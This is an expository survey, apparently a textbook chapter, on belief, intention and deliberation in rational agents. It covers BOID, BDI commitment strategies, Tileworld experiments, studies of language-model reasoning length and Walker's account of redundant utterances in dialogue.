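Believing that it isn't raining has the same value. If a false belief loses more than a true one gains, so that c is greater than g, both values are negative and the agent should suspend judgment. This requires no special logic for belief. The same pattern occurs with actions, since someone with two equally attractive job offers and a week to answer may do best to wait in case she learns something.

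But if g is greater than c, an agent following the formula picks a belief about the rain at random, as the donkey picks a bale, and this seems wrong however much is at stake. If you have to leave the house and getting wet would be a disaster, you should take an umbrella. You can do this while thinking that rain is no more likely than not, because you can use expected utility to decide how to act on an even chance. Doyle and Wellman's example of a case where an agent shouldn't take sides fits this. A parent who finds two children fighting, each saying the other started it, can separate them without forming any belief about who did.

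The agent is therefore forced to choose what to do, not what to believe, and Pollock's argument is stronger than the three-option reply suggests. Doyle can answer that he uses "belief" differently. In his theory, the statements in an agent's memory are raw materials from which it constructs the beliefs it will act on. If they conflict, the agent doesn't have to resolve the conflict permanently, but it must choose some basis for its next action. In this sense, you believe, for the purpose of packing, that it will rain. That is a reasonable way to describe a program that can reason only from definite statements and can't represent an even chance, but it is less convincing as an account of what people mean when they say they believe something.

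### Can anyone believe at will?

Williams argues in *Problems of the Self* that an agent can't believe something just because believing it would be useful. If he is right, believing is not a choice like any other. Many people can't blush at will either, but that is an accident of how their bodies work, and we can imagine someone who could. Williams thinks believing at will is impossible for a deeper reason, because beliefs aim at truth.

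Suppose I could make myself believe things just by deciding to. I would know that this power worked as well on false statements as on true ones. But to believe something is to take it to be true, and I couldn't take a statement to be true while knowing that I had adopted it regardless of its truth. So I could never recognize any of my beliefs as one I had acquired at will. Williams asks how I could then know that I had this ability.

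Williams also argues from perception. Someone whose eyes are working properly comes to believe that there is a bus in front of her because there is one. A state that she could produce at will would lack this regular connection with her surroundings, so it wouldn't be a belief about them. Williams applies this argument to machines too. He describes a machine that gathers information, draws something like inferences and prints its conclusions. Its states go straight to the printer, so it can't be insincere, and for this reason he grants it only "B-states", a simpler relative of beliefs. But even B-states need a regular connection with the environment.

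*Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) describes Jonathan Bennett's reply to the argument from truth, which imagines a community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something because the belief would be good to have, then immediately forget that they did so. They can do this only with beliefs for which they already had some evidence, and if they later find out where a belief came from, they either reject that information or lose the belief. Each of them knows that they have the ability, though they can never point to a present belief that resulted from it. This seems to answer Williams's question about how they could know.

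Hieronymi accepts the counterexample but still thinks Williams's conclusion is right. She distinguishes reasons that bear on whether a claim is true from reasons that bear on whether believing it would be good. Suppose your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence. But if you find that reason convincing, you end up believing that it would be good to believe him innocent, which is a different belief. She also claims that nobody can intend at will. To see why this is plausible, imagine a prize for intending to walk along Walnut Street tomorrow, payable tonight whether or not you go. The prize gives you no reason to walk there, so it is hard to see how it could get you to intend to. If she is right, belief and intention are alike in this respect, and both differ from ordinary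 actions such as raising an arm, which people can do at will.

These arguments are a serious problem for Doyle's castaway, who must believe that rescue will come today in order to survive, while knowing that it is unlikely. They are much less of a problem for Doyle's account of policies. Williams himself allows that a person can bring about a belief indirectly, for example through hypnosis, and someone who decides to trust weather forecasts more doesn't have to believe anything at will. She changes how she will respond to evidence, and then forms her beliefs in response to the forecasts she sees.

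### The BOID architecture

Programmers must decide how an agent's beliefs and motives interact. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes a design in which one mechanism handles both. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a component containing rules of the form "if a, then w". A belief rule might conclude that the conference hotel is full, and an obligation rule that the agent should visit its mother-in-law this weekend.

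Rules can conflict within a component or between components. Counting every combination of one to four components gives 15 types of conflict. The agent resolves conflicts by the order in which it applies its rules. It builds a set of statements, called an extension, as follows:

1. Start with what the agent has observed, which no rule can override.
2. Find the rules that apply. A rule "if a, then w" applies if a is in the set and the negation of w isn't.
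3. Apply the rule with the highest priority, and add its conclusion to the set.
4. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

Whatever the agent adds first blocks anything later that contradicts it. If belief rules have the highest priority, the agent returns to them every time another component adds something, to work out the consequences. For example, after adding an obligation to help the neighbors, it may draw new conclusions about how the evening will go.

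Four components allow 24 orders of priority. Broersen and colleagues call an agent "realistic" if its beliefs come first, which leaves six orders. They name the agent types by which of the other components wins:

| Order | Intentions against new motives | Obligations against desires |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Stable: intentions override both | Social: obligations win |
| BIDO | Stable: intentions override both | Selfish: desires win |
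| BOID | Only obligations override intentions | Social |
| BDIO | Only desires override intentions | Selfish |
| BODI | Open-minded: both override intentions | Social |
| BDOI | Open-minded: both override intentions | Selfish |

In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference and is obliged not to spend too much. It would like a good hotel, but it knows that the secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A BIOD agent applies the obligation before the desire and ends up in a cheap hotel, while a BIDO agent applies the desire first and ends up in a good one.

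### One vacation, two agents

The effect of moving beliefs out of first place is clearest in a smaller example, which Broersen and colleagues take from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. An agent would like a long vacation but can't get time off work. It has three rules:

- Belief: I have no time off.
- Belief: if I have no time off, I won't take a vacation.
- Desire: I take a vacation.

The agent has observed nothing relevant. The table shows what happens under each order.

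| Step | Beliefs override desires | Desires override beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds "no time off" | Adds "vacation" |
| 2 | Adds "no vacation" | Adds "no time off" |
| 3 | Can't apply the desire, which contradicts "no vacation" | Can't apply the belief rule that would add "no vacation" |
| Result | No time off, no vacation | Vacation, no time off |

The agent that puts its desires first is a wishful thinker. It still believes that it has no time off, but its desire stops it from drawing the obvious conclusion, and its planner would start work on a trip that it can't take.

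Putting beliefs first doesn't always prevent wishful thinking. *BOID*, a later revision of the design (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022), discusses an agent that wants decaf coffee and believes that it can have decaf only if some is available. Suppose the original program represents this belief as the rule "if I have decaf, decaf is available". The agent has no information about the coffee supply, so no belief rule applies at first. It then applies its desire and adds "I have decaf", returns to its belief rules, and concludes that decaf is available. Beliefs had priority throughout, but the agent reached this conclusion only because it wants decaf.

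The problem is that the extension is a single set that doesn't mark which statements the agent believes and which it wants to make true. Pandžić and colleagues keep the two separate. Their agent reasons backward from a desire to the conditions for satisfying it, and treats those conditions as things to check. For example, it ends up intending to have decaf if decaf is available, but with no belief about whether it is.

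BOID gives some support to both sides of the debate. A single procedure can apply rules of all four kinds, as we would expect on the unified view. But designers may reasonably choose any of the six realistic orders, depending on the character they want the agent to have, whereas an agent that puts its desires before its beliefs is defective. Pollock's point that practical decisions presuppose beliefs explains why beliefs must come first. The decaf example suggests that the agent must also remember which statements are beliefs.

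### An agent that hears both assertions and proposals

Suppose two companions disagree about which street is the shorter way to work, and the hearer trusts them equally. One says Walnut Street is shorter and proposes taking it, and the other says the same of Chestnut Street. On Pollock's view, the hearer should suspend judgment about which street is shorter and pick one anyway. She can leave their assertions undecided indefinitely, but she has to respond to their proposals in time to get to work.

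On Doyle's view, she asks whether accepting each message would do more good than not accepting it. She will often reach the same answers. But she might ignore the claims about distance if the difference is too small to be worth thinking about, or settle on a belief because having one would prevent an argument every morning.

The difference between the views is clearer if a companion offers to buy her lunch. Lunch can be a good reason to walk along Walnut Street. If believing is a choice like any other, lunch could also be a reason to believe that Walnut Street is shorter, provided that the offer depends on her believing it. Hieronymi would say that it is only a reason to want the belief. An agent that changed its beliefs for rewards would be easy to manipulate, and a false belief gained this way would also affect decisions unrelated to lunch.

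BOID would most naturally send assertions to the belief component and proposals to the others, although Broersen and colleagues model a single agent, for whom other people matter only through norms and commitments. A social agent that treated every proposal as an obligation would accept proposals against its own desires. It would be close to a helpful agent in deciding what to do but would remain autonomous in deciding what to believe. A realistic agent of any type would still reject a proposal to take Walnut Street if it believed the street was closed.

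Walker's separation of belief deliberation from intention deliberation therefore seems the safer design. The agent tests assertions by evidence and compares proposals by what they would achieve. Doyle's economic reasoning is still useful for setting the policies for both, such as how much evidence to require before believing a stranger, or how long to spend checking a claim that would shorten the walk by a minute.

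## When an agent keeps a decision and when it reopens it

An agent has to stop weighing its options at some point in order to act. In Bratman's theory, it stops when it forms an intention. Once the agent in the book example has decided on the bookstore, she no longer compares it with the library and can plan around the decision, perhaps by arranging to have lunch next door. This saves a lot of effort for an agent with little time to think.

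The saving carries a risk because she decided using what she knew at noon. The shop may close early, or she may stop needing the book. Thinking also takes time. As Payne points out, an agent can correctly work out the best option for the world it observed, but the world may have changed by the time it finishes.

Payne quotes a story from *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) about a household robot called Willie. Willie agrees to fetch a beer, never brings it, and explains that it decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes the robot more committed, and it then brings a beer even though its owner said "Never mind" a minute earlier. After Willie is repaired again, its owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie picks up the bottle, smashes it, and later explains that its specifications let it drop any commitment that became impossible to keep.

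### A goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque wanted to specify when an agent may drop a goal. They defined a persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out in symbols. In slightly simplified notation, an agent x has a persistent goal that p, written P-GOAL(x, p), if three conditions hold:

- GOAL(x, LATER p): she wants p to become true.
- BEL(x, ¬p): she believes that it isn't true yet.
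- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)): she won't give up the goal until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE(A, B) means that if B ever comes true, A comes true first.

The first Willie violates the last part of the definition because it dropped the goal while the beer was still available. The second Willie satisfies the whole definition but still annoys its owner. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow a commitment to depend on other beliefs or goals. If Willie's goal depends on the owner wanting a beer, Willie can drop it when the owner says "Never mind."

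The third Willie also seems to satisfy the definition, since it correctly believes that nobody will ever drink that beer, but other principles in the theory rule out what it did. An agent's goals include any action it believes it is about to do, and whatever it believes will follow from its goals. If Willie knew what smashing the last bottle would do, it would have the goals of delivering the beer and of never delivering it, and the theory doesn't allow inconsistent goals. A robot programmed with only the rule for dropping goals would behave like the third Willie.

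Cohen and Levesque define intention as a persistent goal of a particular kind. For an action a, the definition is:

INTEND₁(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark stands for a test that the condition before it holds, and the semicolon means "and then". So x is committed to doing a immediately after believing that she is about to do it. The belief is meant to exclude accidents. Their definition of intending a result has a similar clause. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, illustrate it with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man drives off to murder his uncle, but the thought of it makes him so nervous that he hits and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man hasn't done what he intended, even though his uncle is dead.

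Munindar Singh found several problems with these definitions. They require a persistent goal to be something the agent believes is not yet true, so a lumberjack who has just swung his axe can't intend to swing it again. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intended action to an outcome, so the second swing is meant to make a deeper cut.

Singh's more serious objection is to a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's about success. They prove that an agent's persistent goal will come true if she is never wrong when she believes she has achieved it and doesn't come to believe it impossible before dropping it. Singh imagines having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Under the theorem's conditions, Kohl will get there even if neither he nor Singh tries. This follows because the theory assumes that nobody pursues a goal forever, and it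 lets an agent drop a goal only when she believes it achieved or impossible. The theorem's conditions exclude the second case, which leaves only success. Creel and colleagues add the missing requirement that a committed agent must at some point form a plan and act on it.

### Intending the filling but not the pain

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled usually expects it to hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. She will try again if the filling fails, but she won't look for another way to get hurt if it is painless. An agent that intended every expected result of its actions would treat an anesthetic as an obstacle. How to avoid this is known as the side-effect problem.

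Cohen and Levesque's definition only partly separates what an agent intends from the side effects she expects. In their theory, a goal is whatever holds in all the futures the agent has chosen. If she chooses to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt, all those futures contain pain, so pain is one of her goals. But it need not be a persistent goal, which she would keep until she believed it had been achieved or never would be. If she hears about an anesthetic, she can drop the goal of pain before she believes either, and still have the tooth filled.

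If she is always certain that fillings hurt, she can't separate the two in this way. Creel still lists this among the cases where a persistent goal doesn't extend to its side effects, for two reasons. She could learn that the tooth can't be filled and drop both goals, while still expecting to feel pain at some time in her life. She might also be in pain already, in which case pain isn't something she has yet to achieve. Neither reason has much to do with her not wanting to be hurt, and Creel and colleagues admit that the theory gives the right answer "for the wrong reasons".

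By contrast, the belief, desire and intention (BDI) logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude instead of building it from the other two. Each world the agent believes possible must have a matching goal world, but she may also have goal worlds that match nothing she believes possible. In one of these, the dentist fills her tooth painlessly. A goal must hold in every goal world, so pain isn't one, however firmly she expects it. She can likewise believe that the sun will rise without having the sunrise as a goal.

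This solution is also limited, because the agent still intends every logical truth and everything that follows logically from her intentions. In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) say that this logic solves all the side-effect problems and that Cohen and Levesque's doesn't. But they concede that it captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. According to that thesis, it is irrational to intend something while believing that you won't do it, but not to intend it without believing that you will.

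### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Treating intention as a basic attitude also makes it easy to describe agents that hold on to their intentions to different degrees. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until she believes she has achieved it or no longer believes it possible.
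- An open-minded agent keeps it until she believes she has achieved it or it is no longer one of her goals.

Suppose an agent intends at noon to buy a book at the bookstore because her reading group is discussing it tonight. On the way, she learns three things.

| Time | What she learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | The library has a free copy | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless she changes her goals |
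| 12:10 | The reading group is canceled, so she has no more use for the book | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| 12:20 | The bookstore has closed for the day | Keeps it | Drops it | Has already gone home |

The open-minded agent does best here, but only because she noticed that the cancellation removed her reason for wanting the book. An agent that changed its goals too readily would behave like the first Willie. The news about the library shows another gap in the definitions, which don't include a better alternative among the conditions under which an agent may drop an intention. Whether the open-minded agent reconsiders depends on how she revises her goals, which the definition doesn't specify.

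In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend something only if she believes it possible. The blind agent must keep her intention until she believes she has the book, so she must also go on believing that she can still buy it, even in front of a locked door. The logic also assumes that every intention ends eventually, so she must at some point come to believe that she has bought it. Rao and Georgeff point out that this result holds whether or not the agent acts on her intentions, which makes it less useful than it looks. Singh's objection about Everest is much the same.

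An agent can also be open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, a combination that particularly interests Rao and Georgeff. This agent would go home when the reading group was canceled, but would ignore the free copy at the library. That seems a sensible compromise when plans take a lot of effort to make and goals are easy to check.

### Writing the decision into a program

A program has to check these conditions at particular moments. It does so in a deliberation cycle, the loop in which an agent observes, decides and acts. This version simplifies one of Payne's:

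```
repeat forever:
    observe, and update beliefs
    choose an intention
    make a plan for it
    while the plan has steps left, and the intention
          is neither achieved nor impossible:
        carry out the next step
        observe, and update beliefs
        if reconsider():
            choose an intention again
        if the plan no longer fits:
            make a new plan
```

An agent is single-minded if `reconsider()` always returns "no". It replaces a broken plan but reopens the intention only when the inner loop ends. If the function always returns "yes", the agent weighs its options again after every step and may get little else done.

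In between, the function has to predict whether deliberating would change the agent's mind. Like the override on the IRMA filter, it also has to use much less computation than deliberation. Payne counts the function as working optimally if the agent deliberates when, and only when, this would change its intentions. This standard is a little crude, because it treats a missed chance to save a dollar the same as a missed chance to leave a burning building.

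Most agent programming languages fix the deliberation cycle in advance. Leask and Logan write in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL* that these languages let designers write an agent's plans, but usually not change how the agent commits to plans or divides its time among them. This matters because no single strategy suits every task. If an agent finishes one intention before starting another, it avoids conflicts between them but can't respond to an urgent request. If it takes one step of each in turn, it treats all its users fairly, but a step in one plan may undo a step in another.

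In *Programming Agent Deliberation* (2003), Dastani, de Boer and colleagues proposed letting designers write the deliberation cycle themselves. According to Leask and Logan, Dastani and colleagues provided a small separate language in which a program could call a planner and compare a plan's cost with the gain from achieving its goal. They considered using the agent's own language but thought this would give programmers too much power and make the cycle hard to program.

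Leask and Logan disagree, and use one language, meta-APL, for both. In each cycle, a meta-APL agent first takes in what it perceives, then runs its rules, and finally carries out the steps that the rules have scheduled. Three short rules produce an agent that pursues one intention at a time:

1. If there is no current intention, adopt one of the available plans.
2. If the current plan needs a subgoal, adopt a plan for that.
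3. Schedule the next step.

Changing these rules changes the strategy. Leask and Logan also write an agent that advances all its intentions together but postpones some when their next steps conflict, for instance when one would move the agent left and another right.

A meta-APL agent records the reasons for each plan, and deleting a reason also deletes the plan and its subplans. One of Leask and Logan's examples is a robot that fetches beer. If its designer adds a rule that deletes the owner's request when the robot hears "Never mind", the robot will abandon the trip, as the second Willie should have done. However, the paper's strategies mainly determine which intention to advance, and Leask and Logan leave reconsidering intentions to future work.

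In *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, Fisher implements deliberation as reordering a list of the agent's unachieved goals. At each moment, the agent tries to achieve as many goals as it can, starting from the top. The oldest goal comes first by default, but the agent can reorder the list as its priorities change. A goal leaves the list only when the agent achieves it, so the agent can postpone a goal without reconsidering whether to pursue it. This suits chores better than goals that may become pointless.

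### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette built the Tileworld, the simulated grid of holes and tiles, to study by experiment questions such as how often `reconsider()` should return "yes". Researchers can adjust both the agent and the environment, so they can test the same strategy in stable and unstable environments. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy would depend largely on the environment.

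In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They simplified the game by removing the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole before it disappeared. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious agent replanned after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took. They measured effectiveness as the share of the available points an agent won.

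All the agents did worse as the world changed faster, though by different amounts. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because the cautious agents spent time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better because they abandoned holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones nearby. Boldness helped more when planning took longer.

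How well frequent replanning works depends on how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 30, so if holes last 20 units, it never scores. If planning takes only 0.1 units, the bold agent arrives after 10.1 units and the cautious agent after 11. The cautious agent can then reconsider its course before every step and arrive only 0.9 units later.

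Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that replanned in response to particular events. A bold agent did better if it made a new plan as soon as its target hole disappeared, because it no longer walked to a hole that was gone. This is their most useful result for a designer, because it points to an option between always reconsidering and never reconsidering. An agent can watch for the few changes that would make its current plan worthless, which often takes far less effort than reconsidering everything.

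These agents had a very simple task, though. They could see at once whether a hole was still there, and every point was worth the same to them. Someone halfway through a degree may find it much harder to tell whether her reasons for starting it still hold.

### What further thought is worth

Behind these results is a general rule, that an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected gain from further thought exceeds its cost. The gain comes from the chance that the agent will end up choosing something better:

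gain = Σ p(r) × EU(best option after r) − EU(best option now)

Here r is a possible result of the thinking, and p(r) is its probability. In the earlier book example, going to the bookstore had an expected utility of 5.75. The library had the book with probability 0.6, and finding it there was worth 8. Suppose the agent can check the library's catalog before setting out. If the book is in, she goes to the library, and otherwise she goes to the bookstore. The gain from checking is:

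(0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5.75) − 5.75 = 1.35

If each minute of delay lowers her payoff by 0.2, she should check as long as the check takes less than about seven minutes. The opinion poll was valuable to Phil, the politician, for the same reason.

The same calculation applies whether the agent checks a catalog for new information or thinks about information she already has, because Doyle describes inference as a way of perceiving relationships hidden in one's own beliefs. For example, if she tries to remember whether she saw the book on the library shelf last week, she doesn't know in advance what she will recall.

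Doyle also warns against confusing the effort it took to reach a conclusion with the conclusion's value. The value depends on the question, when the answer arrives and how reliable it is. Having spent an hour planning the trip to the bookstore is therefore no reason to go. It can still be reasonable to keep the plan, since a new one would take more planning.

Following the rule exactly would defeat its purpose. To calculate the gain, the agent needs to know what conclusions it might reach, how likely each one is, and which option would then be best. Finding this out is most of what deliberating involves. The calculation also takes time, which leads to the same regress as deciding how long to think. The 1.35 was easy to calculate only because all the numbers were already given.

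Agents therefore need substitutes that use little computation. An agent might reconsider after a fixed number of steps, when a particular event occurs, or when a large price difference appears. In Doyle's terms, such a rule can be implicitly rational. Designers can use experiments like Kinny and Georgeff's to choose the rule once, in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to do that work for every decision.

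### When language models reason for longer

Researchers can directly measure how much a language model gains from further thought by lengthening or shortening the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did this in *s1*, using a model they had trained on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. When the model produced a signal to stop reasoning, their program replaced it with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. This raised its accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2024 from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two correct answers. Adding "Wait" too many times sent the model into loops.

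More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *When More Is Less*, a paper from the same year, Yuyang Wu and colleagues found that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Their explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but also adds chances to make a mistake. If each step is 99 percent reliable and one error ruins the answer, ten steps succeed about 90 percent of the time, and a hundred succeed about 37 percent of the time.

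Aryo Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and described several in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, also from 2025. Some were very easy questions with irrelevant details added. For example, a model might be told that someone has an apple and an orange, along with a probability that the apple is of a certain variety, and then be asked how many fruits there are. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but were more likely to mistake a question for a familiar puzzle it resembled.

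In another of their tasks, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, the models relied mostly on study hours, which was the best predictor. With more reasoning, they gave more weight to plausible but less useful factors, such as sleep and stress. Showing the models examples with the correct grades largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues chose their tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently.

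The results do challenge an assumption behind the formula for the gain, that an agent that learns nothing useful can still choose what it would have chosen before. Under that assumption, the gain can never be negative, and the only reason to stop thinking is the time it takes. The models in these experiments sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so further thought would have harmed them even if it had taken no time.

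A limit on reasoning can therefore protect a good decision as well as save time, but no single limit suits every question. Writing out the calculation helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task, where the model could check each step. In the grades task, longer reasoning mostly added factors to consider, and without examples the models couldn't tell which ones mattered.

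## Why speakers give reasons the hearer already knows

An agent that limits how long it thinks may overlook something it already knows. A companion could help by mentioning it, but a familiar rule of conversation forbids telling people what they already know. Crone (2017), in *Redundant Utterances & Awareness Dynamics*, quotes the linguist Büring's version: "Don't say known things, don't ask for known things!"

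### The rule and its assumptions

Walker traces the rule to two philosophers of language. Paul Grice advised speakers not to be more informative than the conversation requires, and many readers took this as a ban on repetition. Robert Stalnaker argued that someone who asserts what everybody already presupposes is trying to do something that is already done.

The rule suits programs that plan what to say. The effect of the inform operator is that the hearer knows p, and a planner has no reason to perform an action whose effect already holds. Yet people often make redundant remarks, which Walker (1993) calls a paradox in *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue*. Programs that generated text either included all the optional information the hearer didn't know or left all of it out.

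Walker's *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* describes two agents furnishing a house. One wants the other to realize that a green couch in the study would complete a matched pair. He could just propose the couch. He could also remind her that they intend to put the green chair there, add that two pieces of the same color in one room make a pair, or state the conclusion himself. If she already knows about the chair and about pairs, the rule allows only the proposal.

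This is good advice only if she will work out the rest by herself. Besides the no-autonomy assumption, that hearers accept whatever they hear, Walker finds three assumptions behind the rule:

- Unlimited working memory: everything the hearer knows is available whenever she reasons, so she can't fail to think of the chair.
- Perfect inference, or "logical omniscience": she draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so she can't miss the matched pair.
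- Speech as the only cost: the agents should use as few utterances as possible, and the hearer's effort in remembering and inferring doesn't count.

Neither people nor programs meet the first two conditions. When remembering and inferring take effort, the third condition also seems arbitrary, because a short sentence from the speaker might save the hearer a long search through her memory.

### What a warrant is worth

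The rule does have a sensible basis, which a small calculation can show. The numbers are only an illustration. A hearer has a rival option worth 50 to her. The proposal is worth either 40 or 60, and she considers the two equally likely. Without a warrant, the proposal has an expected value of 50, so she can expect 50 whatever she chooses. If the speaker tells her which value is correct, she will accept the proposal when it is worth 60 and keep her rival option when it isn't:

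0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55

The information raises her expected result by 5, so the message is worthwhile if communicating it lowers that result by less than 5. An agent deciding whether to check a library catalog before setting out would make the same calculation.

If she has no rival option, she accepts the proposal whatever she learns, so the message doesn't help her. Her expected result is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 with or without it.

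The gain also depends on how close the decision is. If her rival option is worth 45, the message is worth 2.5. If the rival is worth 30 or 70, the message is worth nothing, because neither piece of news would change her choice. A speaker who wants to be brief should therefore save reasons for close decisions.

The calculation assumes that the speaker would report either value, but people who want a proposal accepted tend to mention only what favors it. Even so, a hearer who knows that the speaker would have mentioned a value of 60 can infer from the speaker's silence that the value is 40.

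But the calculation can't explain a remark that Walker quotes from a conversation about which Indian restaurant to go to for lunch: "Listen to Ramesh. He's Indian." Everyone already knew that Ramesh was Indian and could have allowed for it in deciding how much his advice was worth, so hearing it again shouldn't have changed any of their estimates. By the calculation, the second sentence gained them nothing, and if speaking takes any effort, the speaker should have stopped after the first.

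Walker and Rambow, in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, also start from the idea that a warrant works by showing the hearer an action's utility. But they conclude that a speaker also needs to consider what the hearer is attending to. In the utility calculation, a fact is either known or unknown, and a hearer who knows a fact is assumed to use it.

### Knowing a reason and having it in mind

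Walker therefore distinguishes what a hearer knows from what is salient to her, meaning accessible in her working memory while she reasons. Someone may have known for years that Ramesh is Indian and still not think of it while comparing restaurants.

Walker's discourse inference constraint is the hypothesis that people in a dialogue draw inferences only from propositions that are currently salient. In a standard logic of belief, an agent B who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, also believes Q:

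Bel(B, P) ∧ Bel(B, P → Q) → Bel(B, Q)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Walker replaces this with two rules:

Say(A, B, P) → Salient(B, P)

Salient(B, P) ∧ Bel(B, P) ∧ Salient(B, P → Q) ∧ Bel(B, P → Q) → Bel(B, Q)

The first rule is that whatever A says to B becomes salient for B. The second is that B draws the conclusion if she believes both premises and both are salient for her. If either premise isn't salient, she doesn't draw the conclusion, even though she believes both.

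In the restaurant example, P is that Ramesh is Indian and Q is that he will know a good Indian restaurant. The speaker made P salient by saying it. He didn't say that an Indian would know good Indian restaurants, but the second rule requires that premise to be salient too. He presumably expected P to bring it to mind, and the two rules don't include this step. *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure* (Walker, 1995) presents a later model that allows for it, in which a topic under discussion can trigger automatic retrieval of associated facts.

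Under Perrault's belief transfer rule, a hearer by default comes to believe what the speaker says, but under Walker's first rule it only becomes salient to her. Walker's rule suits an autonomous hearer, who can refuse to believe a claim but can hardly avoid thinking of it when she hears it. The rule also suggests why a shared fact makes a good reason. The hearer may dispute a new claim, but if she already believes it, the speaker only has to bring it to mind. Walker and Rambow make much the same point about a speaker who argues that Clinton must take a stand because he's the President. The speaker is more likely to convince the hearer because she already knows that Clinton is the President.

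Another reason can still outweigh a salient one. Walker and Rambow quote a speaker on her way to work who didn't want to take a certain route: "It may be shorter, but I don't like it." She had the distance in mind but cared more about a pleasant walk. If she had been late, they suggest, she might have taken the shorter route.

In her 1995 model, Walker treats salient propositions as those held in working memory, which she compares to a computer's cache, a small, fast store beside a larger, slower one. Drawing on earlier psychology, she suggests working memory holds two or three sentences, or about seven propositions. New items push out older ones, and an inference requires all its premises to be in the cache together. An inference from four premises is therefore harder than one from two, even for someone who knows all four.

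A caller to the radio show illustrates the limit. He said that his daughter was working, and the host broke in to ask his name. He answered "Hank" and went on, "as well as her husband", which is easy to follow. Walker argues that if the host had also checked how to spell "Hank", the same continuation would be hard or even impossible to interpret, because the extra exchange would have pushed the daughter's job out of working memory. Hank could then make himself easier to understand by breaking the redundancy rule and repeating what he had said: "My problem is that my daughter is working, as well as her husband."

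### Redundant remarks on the radio

The 55 radio dialogues come from a Philadelphia show called *Speaking of Your Money* and run from 23 to 100 turns each. Martha Pollack and Julia Hirschberg collected and transcribed them. Walker searched them for informationally redundant utterances, meaning those whose content an earlier utterance in the dialogue had already stated, entailed, presupposed or implied. About 12 percent of the utterances met this definition.

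Walker then looked for patterns in how far each redundant utterance was from its antecedent (the earlier utterance or utterances that supplied its content), how the two were logically related, and what intonation the speaker used. She concluded that redundant utterances have at least three functions:

- They show the speaker's attitude to what the other person said. A caller named Ray asks whether his mother's income from a certificate of deposit means that he can't claim her as a dependent. The host says that it does, and Ray replies, "It does", without a questioning tone. This is evidence that he heard the answer and accepts it.
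- They direct attention to something that may have slipped the hearer's mind. After a long digression, the host reminds a caller, "They're all 6 month certificates."
- They make a consequence explicit. A caller named Jane says that she could take an annuity of $125.45 a month, and the host remarks, "You're only getting 1500 a year."

A remark can have more than one function. The host wants Jane to take a lump sum of about $17,000 instead of the annuity. Multiplying the monthly payment by twelve gives him a yearly figure to compare with what the lump sum could earn. At the 10 percent he says she could easily get, the lump sum would earn $1,700 a year, which is more than the annuity pays, and she would still have the $17,000. Jane could have done the multiplication herself, but by doing it for her, the host turns a fact she supplied into a reason to take his advice.

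The reminder about the certificates is the best evidence in the corpus for the discourse inference constraint. The caller had asked whether to keep her money in certificates. The host established that they all ran for six months and suggested spreading the money around. After 14 utterances about her retirement investments, he returned to the certificates. He repeated his suggestion and the fact that they all ran for six months, then said that he didn't like putting all his eggs in one basket. The caller had to recognize that her certificates were an example of this, and that this was a reason to spread the money around.

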